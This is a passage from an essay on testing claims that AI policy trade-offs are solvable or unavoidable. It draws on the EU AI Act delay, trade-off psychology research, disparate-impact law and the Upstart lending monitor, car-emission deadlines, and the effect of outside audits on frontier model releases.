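The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the new law, gives two kinds of reason for the changes. The practical one is that companies lacked the help they needed to comply, most importantly harmonised standards, which are technical documents that turn a general duty into specific steps. A company that follows these standards can presume it complies with the law. The standards were late, as were official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

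The other reason is competitiveness. The Commission made the proposal part of a programme to strengthen Europe's economy and reduce the regulatory burden. Its slides for national governments, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), call simplification "a support tool to EU competitiveness". Economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Europe "cannot afford to pay the price" of failing to keep up, according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. He presented the need to keep up as unavoidable, but a broad statement about a changing world can't show that Europe needed this particular delay.

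Late standards can explain the new dates, but not why companies need to do less to make sure their staff understand AI, a change that rests on the argument about burden. However, the EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, for which it had already published a code of practice, even though the executives had asked for a pause on those too. This suggests that missing guidance was a real reason for the delay.

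The economic case is weak. The Commission estimated that the AI proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million in administrative costs, or 66 to 96 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. Savings that small would do little for European growth. Any larger benefit would have to come from new products and investment, and the Commission described the proposal's other benefits as "non-quantifiable".

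It also didn't estimate how much the delay would harm the people the rules protect. It expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the proposal kept the main requirements and the types of system covered. But a requirement that hasn't taken effect can't protect someone whose job application is rejected by a biased program in 2027. That person could still sue under discrimination law, though perhaps without the records the Act would have required the developer to keep.

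The Commission published no full impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The European Parliament and the national governments, which had to approve the law, then chose different options on several points.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Six or 12 months after the Commission finds that compliance tools are ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates |
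| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must also support it |
| Registration of systems in high-risk areas that the developer judges not to be high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content | Six months | Four months |

The start date is the clearest example of a value choice that a comparison could have revealed. Under the proposal, if the Commission had found in December 2026 that the tools were ready, the duties on hiring systems would have started in June 2027. They now start in December 2027 even if the standards arrive early. Starting the duties when the tools are ready follows directly from the practical reason for delay. But CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes this arrangement as a "moving target" for businesses, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen's evidence on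 uncertainty supports fixed dates. Legislators therefore had to weigh earlier protection against predictability.

The Omnibus itself holds developers in a similar position to a higher standard. It eases a conflict between privacy and fairness by letting more of them use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias. But they must first record why other data, including synthetic data, would not work.

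### Whether the delay was forced

In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. On-time delivery would have given companies 15 months before the duties were due to begin in August 2026. Businesses report needing at least 12 months to comply with even one standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The timetable was workable, but it left only three months to spare for a large set of standards on a new technology. The experts also had to start work before legislators agreed on the Act's text in December 2023.

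The standards were delayed, and by late 2025 companies had good reason to say they couldn't prepare properly, so in practice they faced a dilemma. A careful company could still have tried to meet the Act's requirements without the standards, but it would have spent more and been less sure of complying.

The Commission could truthfully say in November 2025 that companies weren't ready, but EU institutions and national governments had helped to cause this. In the new law, legislators blame the late arrival of standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities. The Commission was responsible for most of the guidance, and it can adopt common specifications as a substitute when standards are missing. National governments had to set up the authorities. The EU only partly controlled the standards bodies, and industry experts did much of the drafting of the standards.

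In 2026, EU legislators could still have started some of the postponed duties on time, because these don't depend much on technical standards. For example, employers were to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public bodies were to assess how such a system might affect people's rights. Employers might have struggled to tell which systems counted as high-risk without the Commission's guidelines, but many cases, such as a program that ranks job applicants, were fairly clear.

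The new ban on AI-made sexual images also undermines any claim that an AI safety duty can't start until standards exist. From December 2026, a developer whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which the law explains with examples such as content filters. Legislators trusted developers and courts to apply this general test without standards. This would be harder for the high-risk rules, which cover many kinds of product and sometimes require approval by outside bodies.

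The same problem could return in December 2027, because the duties will start then whether or not the standards are finished. Legislators told the Commission to have everything ready in time but specified no consequence if it doesn't.

### Whether harmful systems count as innovation

Before the Commission published its proposals, European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, joined more than 100 organisations in calling the planned changes the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. They were objecting to a larger package that also changed data protection law. A Commission official said that "simplification is not deregulation", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). The official was right that most of the high-risk requirements would survive. But the delay does more than postpone them, as the campaigners argued, because companies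 can now sell exempt systems for years.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, reject the idea that Europe must choose between regulation and innovation, calling it a "false dichotomy". They use "innovation" to mean responsible innovation, which excludes any system that systematically violates people's rights. Two of the four work for a group of online marketplaces, so this view isn't held only by campaigners.

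Suppose the high-risk rules stop ten new hiring programs. Six discriminate illegally, and the other four are fair, but their makers can't afford the paperwork. A study like the one on apps missing after the EU's data protection law would count all ten as lost products. Eguiluz and colleagues would reasonably leave out the six, because nobody is entitled to the benefits of illegal discrimination. But their definition doesn't help with the other four. Europeans still have to decide whether stopping the six is worth losing the four, and whether simpler paperwork would save those four.

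Their historical evidence has a similar limit. They write that in 1959 an air passenger in the US or Canada had a one-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about one in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. They credit increasingly strict rules, but aircraft and navigation technology also improved. The figures show that an industry can thrive under strict safety rules, but not that every rule helps.

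Eguiluz and colleagues also cite SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court stopped in 2020 for violating human rights. (The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a separate scandal about childcare benefits, not over SyRI as they say.) The court relied on existing human rights law, so Europeans have some protection while the AI Act is delayed. But the court ruled only after the government had used the system on people in poor neighbourhoods.

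Their best example of a rule that serves both values is the regulatory sandbox, in which a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision and avoids fines by following an agreed plan. The Act originally required every member country to provide one by August 2026, but the deadline is now August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). So the EU also postponed one of the measures meant to make safety and innovation compatible.

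Business groups thought the Commission's proposal did too little. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, asked legislators to agree on the delay first and then consider wider changes to the Act without "artificial time pressure". One clear advantage of separate votes was that a legislator could have accepted that the standards were late without also accepting weaker duties. But DIGITALEUROPE also wanted legislators to assess whether the Act "works in practice", which they cannot do for the high-risk duties until those duties start.

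The think tank ITIF had already used Draghi's findings to demand broader deregulation. In *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), it argued that if a rule is too onerous for small businesses, the EU should drop it for large ones too. That would treat companies equally, but people would lose the rule's protection from large companies, which can afford to comply much more easily and probably affect many more people.

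## How audiences respond, and who escapes blame

Someone who calls a choice unavoidable is often asking not to be blamed for it. How people respond depends partly on which values they think were in conflict. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested this with stories about a hospital administrator. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods such as money. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against a budget, while a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another.

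### The administrator and the liver transplant

Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who decides how a large hospital uses its resources. In the taboo versions, Robert could pay for a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or spend the $1 million on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic versions, the hospital had only one liver, and Robert could give it to Johnny or to an equally sick six-year-old boy. The versions also differed in whether Johnny got the transplant and whether Robert decided quickly and easily or with great difficulty after long thought.

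Participants rated the decision and their feelings about it on seven-point scales. The researchers combined ratings such as "immoral", "unfair" and "disgusted" into an outrage score, with 7 the highest. They also asked whether Robert should lose his job or be punished, and whether participants would end a friendship with him over the decision.

When Robert weighed Johnny's life against money, outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. When he chose between Johnny and another boy, outrage was about the same whichever boy he saved (3.72 for Johnny and 3.81 for the other boy). When Robert deliberated for a long time, participants were angrier about the taboo choice between a life and money, but less angry about the tragic choice between two lives.

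| Average outrage | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One boy's life against another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert most harshly when he thought for a long time and then chose the money (5.71), and least harshly when he saved Johnny at once (1.51). Even when he saved Johnny, he got worse ratings if he had hesitated. The researchers suggest that people distrust anyone who needs that long to think about what a child's life is worth in dollars. When he had to choose between two children, participants took his slowness as respect for the seriousness of the decision, but their rating was only mildly favorable, at 3.18 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

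The stories varied the decision's difficulty and duration together, so the results can't show which one mattered. Their effects may differ. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, note that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because people refuse to trade it at all. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns.

Audiences also differ in what they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt a child. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The study included only 12 libertarians, though the difference was very large. An AI company may likewise have investors who regard cutting a safety budget as ordinary management and customers who find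 it shocking.

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to AI companies is an inference. The closest one was about statistical prediction. Participants played insurance agents and set a price for insuring a home in an area with a high risk of fire. Some then learned that 70% of the people in that area were black, compared with 10% in the safest area, and could change their price. Of the participants with the most liberal views on race, 27 out of 52 lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The fire risk hadn't changed, but many liberals no longer thought it was an acceptable basis for the price. A developer who publishes a correlation between a risk score and race risks a similar reaction, which a developer who never checks for the correlation may avoid.

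A direct test involving AI would be easy to design. Robert could become an executive who cancels a chatbot's safety tests, in one version to save money and in another to release a medical tool sooner.

### Turning a taboo trade-off into a tragic one

The executive in that second version would probably get more sympathy. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concludes that people condemn taboo trade-offs but "often acquiesce" when someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. For example, Tetlock and colleagues report that people softened their opposition to organ sales if they could be convinced both that sales would save patients who would otherwise die and that poor people would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation.

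Those people had heard reasons to change their minds, so their acquiescence doesn't show they were fooled. Robert's taboo choice could also be described as tragic, because hospital equipment and good doctors save lives. If the $1 million would have saved three other children, the participants who condemned him for keeping it condemned the choice that saved more lives. But the story didn't say how many patients the money would help. If the hospital would have spent it on a new lobby, calling the choice tragic would be deceptive. An audience therefore needs to know where the money would go to judge whether the redescription is honest.

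The same question applies to Altman's post about teenagers and ChatGPT, which set safety against privacy and freedom. Many people hold all three sacred. A critic could describe the same policy as a trade-off between teenagers' safety and the size of OpenAI's business. Both descriptions could be accurate, but if people react to AI companies as they did to Robert, they will judge OpenAI more harshly if they accept the second. They would also react differently to his remark that OpenAI had consulted experts, because long consultation looks responsible in a conflict between safety and privacy but suspicious in one between safety and revenue.

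Redescribing a decision may also affect the people who make it. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that when moral norms conflict in war, taboos against certain weapons can stop restraining individuals. An officer who would never use a forbidden weapon to save money might consider using it to save soldiers. An engineer who thinks of a shorter safety test as a way to get medicines to patients sooner may likewise find it easier to accept, and may sincerely believe the explanation the company later gives the public.

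### Denying, accepting or delegating the choice

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that societies disguise tragic choices. A disguise would let a government pay for only some of the treatments that patients need while still saying that no life has a price. People who accept the disguise don't have to face the trade-off, and they have nobody to question about it.

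Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. One, which he calls illusionism, is to deny the tragedy. This protects people from guilt and endless second-guessing, but it depends on their not seeing the truth, and it may fail if the conflict keeps coming back. Danaher regards some philosophical arguments as sophisticated illusionism, such as the argument that a doctor who saves the patient with more years to live has no remaining duty to the other. Calling an AI conflict solvable would be illusionism only if the claim were false, so a company that already has a design serving both values isn't denying a tragedy.

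Another response is to make the choice openly and accept responsibility for it. Most people would admire this, but Danaher warns that it can lead to unfair punishment. If every option wrongs somebody, critics can always blame the decision-maker for not choosing the option they preferred. This argument is a reasonable defence of a doctor who had one ventilator and two patients, but a weaker one of a company that helped create its own dilemma, which Nussbaum's tragic question is meant to reveal. Danaher also defines tragic choices very broadly. His examples include giving money to a charity that treats parasitic worms instead of one for homeless people. By that standard almost every budget is tragic, so a company does little to defend its decision by calling it tragic.

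The remaining response is to delegate the choice. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may ask an arbitrator, and a doctor with two equally deserving patients may toss a coin. But delegating to a person only moves the burden. Danaher gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that others don't have to. A machine could take on that work without suffering, so he thinks delegating to one can sometimes be better. People must then accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible for it.

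Other philosophers reply that delegation only hides a human choice. Danaher summarises their view that people can trace a machine's actions back to whoever designed or supervised it, much as they hold owners responsible for trained animals. Suppose a hospital installs a program that gives ventilators to the patients likely to live longest. A 50-year-old then gets a ventilator ahead of an 80-year-old because the hospital set the program to count years of life. The doctor on duty no longer has to choose, which is a relief, but the hospital chose months earlier and could have chosen differently. Using a coin toss instead would also reflect a human decision that age should not count.

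This objection seems right about the hospital, but it doesn't refute Danaher's narrower claim that delegation is sometimes worthwhile. People could excuse the doctor and still demand that the hospital justify its program. The danger is that they will blame the doctor and excuse the hospital instead. Danaher cites research by Elish on "moral crumple zones", in which people blame harm on the user of an automated system, who had little control over its design. A doctor who had only 30 seconds to overrule the program might take the blame for a rule that managers wrote.

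### What AI practitioners say about responsibility

All three responses appear in Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. The study draws on 57 interviews with people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 participants, including managers, data scientists, researchers and a diplomat. Anthis and colleagues asked them whether they saw trade-offs between the goals and values in their field.

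Some participants denied that there were any conflicts, even when the interviewer asked again. One, called Davood, said acting ethically did not conflict with making money, because nobody would buy an untrustworthy model. His argument relies on the market to solve the conflict, which works only if customers can tell which models to trust. In the Pell Grant example, the company would have profited from the omission.

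Participants who did see trade-offs consistently thought that someone else was responsible for making them. Diana expected companies to recruit people from outside the field to make them. Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, said his role was to tell other groups that their goals conflicted and that they would have to choose. He told them, "We will not be holding either choice against you."

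Each of these answers may be correct. A policy adviser often has no authority to decide, and a data scientist can't choose what the company sells. But if the adviser leaves the choice to the company, and the company leaves it to a newly hired specialist, the specialist may arrive after the product has been built. Everyone involved can then truthfully say the decision wasn't theirs, which creates a responsibility gap even without an autonomous machine.

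Participants were just as uncertain about who was to blame for harm. Simon, who sold customer-service tools, said that developers keep building on one another's work, so nobody is fully accountable for the whole. Others blamed developers, as the only people who knew enough to fix a problem such as bias. Most often, participants blamed the data, which leaves out the people who decided which data to collect and whether to release a system trained on them. One participant, Manish, similarly argued that developers could not simply close their eyes and blame what went into the system.

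Erik was one exception, and his example shows that people in the industry can sometimes refuse work. When the government offered his company a contract to automate decisions about university scholarships, he blocked it because he thought it was a bad idea. He took responsibility at some cost to his business.

Anthis and colleagues found their participants through LinkedIn events and don't claim they are representative. One researcher coded all the interviews, and they don't report how many participants gave each kind of answer. The interviews took place well before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people in the industry think about blame. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners pass these choices on, but not of how common this is or whether it is worse in AI than in banking or medicine.

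### What polls can show

Politicians who want to slow AI down, or speed it up, often claim public support. AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI had been developing "too fast". This is strong evidence of unease, though the poll came during heavy news coverage of rogue agents and of Amodei's call for a slowdown. People who think AI is developing too fast can still oppose a particular law, or refuse to give up anything for a slower pace. AP also writes that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but it gives no figure and doesn't say what people would rank lower.

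The wording of a question can make the same public look as if it supports either side. Here are three questions that a pollster might ask:

1. Should AI companies have to pass safety tests before releasing a powerful model?
2. Should the United States lead the world in AI?
3. Should AI companies have to pass safety tests if this delays new medicines by a year?

Suppose that 80 of 100 people say yes to the tests and 75 say yes to American leadership. A supporter of regulation can cite the 80 and an opponent can cite the 75. But at least 55 people must have said yes to both, since only 20 rejected the tests and only 25 rejected American leadership. Those 55 are being consistent, because neither question included a trade-off. Asking about each value separately lets people assume they can have both.

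The third question does mention a delay, so the answers reveal more about people's priorities, but they depend on how long the delay is. Someone who would accept a month might reject five years, so a poll that gives only one length can't show how much safety people want. The pollster also assumes that tests delay medicines. If companies could run the tests while regulators reviewed the medicines, there might be no delay, and people would be choosing between two options when a better one was available. A fairer poll would vary the length of the delay between respondents and let them say they doubt there would be one.

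Some people may object to the question itself. Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students how insulted they would feel if someone merely asked for their views on a taboo trade-off, and counted the answers as part of their measure of moral outrage. A respondent who says that no medicine is worth any risk to human life may be stating a principle rather than predicting their vote. The researchers note that people's actual choices may contradict such statements.

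Elections give some evidence of how people respond. In November 2026, one exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size. The wording combines two subjects, so it groups voters worried about superintelligence with those worried about data centre construction. It also doesn't show which side voters were on, since someone who wanted faster AI development could have given the same answer.

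Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. This is firmer evidence because the votes decided actual restrictions, and people who wanted the jobs or tax revenue from a data centre could vote against them. But data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and people who voted for restrictions may have been thinking about their bills. Such votes can slow the construction of AI infrastructure without showing that voters would accept a slower or less capable AI system in return for safety.

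## How to test a claim that a conflict is solvable or unavoidable

Voters can't easily check whether safety requires giving up speed, because the people who say it does usually hold the evidence. Courts and regulators have dealt with this problem in other fields for decades. They may ask whether a milder measure would be enough, look for a fairer method that works as well, or set a target before anyone knows how to reach it.

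### Whether a milder measure would do

In many countries, courts use a test called proportionality to review restrictions on people's rights or freedoms. The government must first show that it has a legitimate aim, then that the restriction helps to achieve it, and then that the restriction is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well. The court weighs the benefit against the loss only after the government has shown all three.

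In 1979 the European Court of Justice applied this kind of reasoning to cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol. Germany banned fruit liqueurs below 25%. The government argued, among other things, that the ban was needed to protect consumers from unfair trading, since weaker drinks were cheaper to make. The court rejected this argument because one alternative, a label stating the alcohol content, would protect consumers well enough.

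The test's weak point is the phrase "as well", because whoever defines the aim can decide the result. Suppose a regulator wants a website to check every visitor's passport, which would keep out 95% of children. Estimating ages from a selfie, and asking for a passport only in unclear cases, would keep out 93%. Checking every passport counts as necessary if the aim is to exclude as many children as possible, but not if the aim is to exclude at least 90%. OpenAI decided the result this way when it measured every alternative to copyrighted text against "today's leading AI models".

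Sanderson and colleagues describe a similar test for AI developers, borrowed from medical ethics. Developers may override one value for the sake of another only if they have a realistic chance of achieving their purpose and infringe the overridden value as little as possible. A bank that adds face images to its voice checks would need a realistic chance of stopping fraud with them, and would have to collect as few as it could.

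### The search for a less discriminatory model

US discrimination law puts a similar question to private companies. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1971, a practice can be illegal if it puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended that. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain how such a case proceeds against a lender:

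1. A rejected applicant shows that the lender's model approves, for example, fewer women than men.
2. The lender shows that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that meets the need equally well with a smaller gap.

A loan applicant usually has neither the lender's data nor the computers to search for a fairer model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the law should make developers search before they use a model with unequal effects. Under that rule, a lender that never searched could not claim business necessity. They think a fairer model almost always exists, because equally accurate models can treat groups differently, but a developer who tests only for accuracy is unlikely to find it.

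The proposed duty covers lending, housing and employment. A developer would test for disparities before and after release, try other versions of the model, and record why it stopped looking for alternatives. Some changes take very little work. In one example, researchers took a model that chose which tax returns to audit and had it predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud. This reduced the disparity without new data.

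One example of such a search comes from Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The model approved significantly fewer black applicants than white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of the model's inputs and different training settings, and found several fairer versions. To decide whether these performed as well as the original, the monitor estimated the uncertainty in the original's performance, in points on Upstart's own error measure.

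| Alternative | Gap in approvals | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One version | Smaller for black and Hispanic applicants | Within 10 points of the original |
| Another version | Smaller still | Within 20 points, but not 10 |

Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. The monitor reasoned that a lender that already tolerates that much uncertainty has little reason to reject a model within the same range. This is sensible, but a model that is probably eight points worse could still cost real money over many loans. Black and colleagues, two of whom had advised a civil rights group involved in the case, regard the search as a success. It did show that fairer models existed, but it took almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model under examination.

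A court can't settle these disputes with numbers alone. Laufer and colleagues prove that someone can nearly always construct a rule that scores perfectly on accuracy and fairness. For example, the rule could approve everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, reject everyone who didn't, and approve every new applicant. It would make no errors on the old data and treat all groups of new applicants equally, but it would bankrupt the lender. They conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative would plausibly work on future applicants, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original. They also prove that finding a fairer model can be extremely hard for a computer, but their experiments suggest that this seldom prevents a useful search in practice.

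Searching for a fairer model also conflicts with privacy, because a lender can't measure a racial gap without knowing or guessing its applicants' race. And a fairer version of a bad model may still be bad. For example, Black and colleagues argue that landlords should stop using programs that screen tenants by eviction and criminal records, because past discrimination has affected those records too much.

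### What remains of the legal duty

Federal agencies have since abandoned much of the doctrine. President Trump's April 2025 executive order called for an end to disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Walsh and Sawchuk, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, 2026). The departments of Justice, Labor and Education removed this liability from their rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Labor Department said its change would lower compliance costs and reduce constitutional concerns (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026).

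The change to credit law matters most for cases like Upstart's. A federal regulation had included an "effects test" for lenders since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the test in April 2026, arguing that the credit statute doesn't authorise claims about unintended effects. The new rule took effect on 21 July.

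Fair-lending groups and two firms had sued in May, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association brought another case in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In November the CFPB told the first court that its critics' case was largely a disagreement about policy (Perera, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, 2026).

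Even if the challengers win, lenders may escape liability for what they do in the meantime. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that the credit statute protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders therefore have less reason to look for a fairer model now.

The doctrine still applies elsewhere. Congress wrote it into employment law, so agencies can stop enforcing it there but cannot repeal it. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own rules, but Nixon Peabody advises landlords in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that court precedent still recognises these claims. State laws may also recognise them. None of these laws yet includes the full duty to search that Black and colleagues want, and they wrote in 2024 that no court had addressed the question.

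### Setting a target before the means exist

Proportionality and disparate impact tests compare options that someone can already describe. Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that no available product meets, and relies on a deadline to make companies invent one that does.

The US Congress did this in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, which required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Congress had some reason to doubt the companies' claims about feasibility. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they had settled without admitting it.

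The law also set a test for claims that the deadline was impossible. A company could get one more year if it showed that it had tried in good faith and that the technology wasn't available, and if the delay was in the public interest. The manufacturers applied in 1972, and Environmental Protection Agency head William Ruckelshaus refused. In February 1973, a federal appeals court told him to reconsider, partly because wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one. He granted the extra year but set interim limits, and most new cars in 1975 had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones.

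| Pollutant | Original deadline (model year) | When the original limit finally applied |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981, with some exemptions |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

The carmakers were largely right that they couldn't convert their whole range by 1975, but it was possible to build a car that clean. By the end of 1972, a small Honda had met the 1975 limits in government tests without a catalytic converter. The deadline helped turn a practical dilemma into a solved problem, though for years longer people breathed dirtier air than Congress had promised them.

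Forcing an industry to solve a problem doesn't always work. In 1990 California required that 2% of the new cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust, but it dropped the target in 1996 because batteries weren't good enough. Regulators also need something to measure. They can measure the carbon monoxide from a car, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk that a chatbot will help cause a disaster. Regulators could more easily set targets for narrower quantities, such as how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reduced that rate under a commitment of its own.

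### Questions for either claim

These procedures suggest six questions for anyone who says that a conflict is solvable or unavoidable:

1. Which constraint does the claim hold fixed?
2. Who fixed it?
3. What alternatives did anyone try?
4. Who measured the cost?
5. Who bears it?
6. What result would show that the claim is false?

A solvability claim is a promise unless the solution already exists, so whoever makes it should answer three more:

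7. By what date will the solution be in use?
8. What test must it pass?
9. Who carries the harm until then?

If the answer is "nobody" or "we don't know," a legislator shouldn't treat the claim as settled, though the answer doesn't refute it.

### Whether outside audits would slow frontier releases

Opponents of audit laws sometimes claim that mandatory outside audits would unavoidably slow the release of frontier models. They usually assume that the auditor starts only after the company has finished its own work. Under that assumption, a company that would release a new model after six weeks of testing must also wait for the audit.

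| Audit | Delay if the auditor finds no fault |
|---|---|
| Four weeks, after the company's tests | Four weeks |
| Four weeks, alongside the company's tests | None |
| Eight weeks, alongside the company's tests | Two weeks |
| Once a year, with releases free to continue | None |

Legislators can change whether an audit has to come before a release, and companies can change how early they let auditors in. They have less control over the number of qualified auditors, at least for a few years. A company may also have a good reason to refuse early access, since it might change the model during the audit and make the auditor start again.

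The yearly audits in Illinois need not delay any particular release, but they don't start until 2028, so there is no record of how long they take. The closest precedent is METR's 11-week visit to Anthropic. Anthropic kept releasing models during the visit, which shows that outside experts can work inside a lab without stopping its business. But METR had no power to block a release, so an audit with legal force could take longer.

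Nobody independent seems to have measured how much audits delay developers. A developer could estimate the delay from its own schedule, but it would gain from a high estimate. The estimate should leave out any delay caused by a dangerous fault that the audit finds, because audits exist to find such faults.

If the release is delayed, the company loses revenue and perhaps part of its lead, and customers wait for a better product. If the release goes ahead without the audit, a fault the audit would have caught harms people, many of whom may never have used the model. A competitor whose release is also due for an audit loses less from the delay than one that has just caught up.

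The claim needs a result that would count against it. Before the audits begin, each developer could agree to record the day a model was otherwise ready for release and the day the auditor finished, and the auditor could countersign both dates. If the auditor finished first in nearly every case over two years, audits of that design would not have slowed releases. Comparing release dates before and after the law would be much less reliable, because many other things affect them.

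On present evidence, the claim is plausible for an audit that must follow a company's own tests, but weak for a yearly audit. Even if it is true, a delay might not be bad. Someone who supports Amodei's proposed compulsory wait might welcome a few weeks' delay for an audit.

Supporters of audits claim the opposite, that better tools will soon let auditors keep up with developers. They could set January 2028 as the deadline, in time for the Illinois audits. A laboratory could test the tools by planting ten serious faults in a model and seeing whether auditors find at least nine within four weeks. Until the tools pass, releasing models after weaker audits puts the harm on the public, and delaying releases puts it on companies and their customers. Supporters who won't choose between the two leave the hardest part of the conflict for someone else to decide.

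### What the questions can't settle

Answering nine questions takes time, and a party that benefits from delay can use them to prolong it. Delay favors a system's owner if the system stays in use during the inquiry, and its opponents if it stays off the market. Two years of study did not give Upstart's borrowers a fairer model. Interim rules reduce this problem, as they did for cars in 1975, by giving people some protection while the argument continues. The inquiry should also match the stakes, since a change to a chatbot's tone hardly needs an independent monitor.

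The experts may also favour whoever pays them. An auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient, and the largest developers would hire their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. People who sell the tests have interests too. SolasAI, which makes software that checks lenders' models for discrimination, is one of the firms suing the CFPB. In Upstart's case, the lender and two advocacy groups agreed on the monitor, so neither side could pick a friendly expert alone. Publishing the methods and results also lets outsiders find mistakes, though a company may have to keep some security details secret.

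Some conflicts will remain after every test. Suppose a thorough search leaves a lender with two models, and the fairer one approves 300 more black applicants a year but leads to 20 more defaults. More analysis might make these figures more precise, but it can't determine how many defaults the extra loans are worth. Upstart and the groups that had challenged it couldn't agree on a similar question, and they jointly asked regulators for guidance. A regulator that answered would have to defend its choice in public, and Congress could overrule it. Under the CFPB's current rule, a lender can make that choice privately unless another law or a court prevents it.
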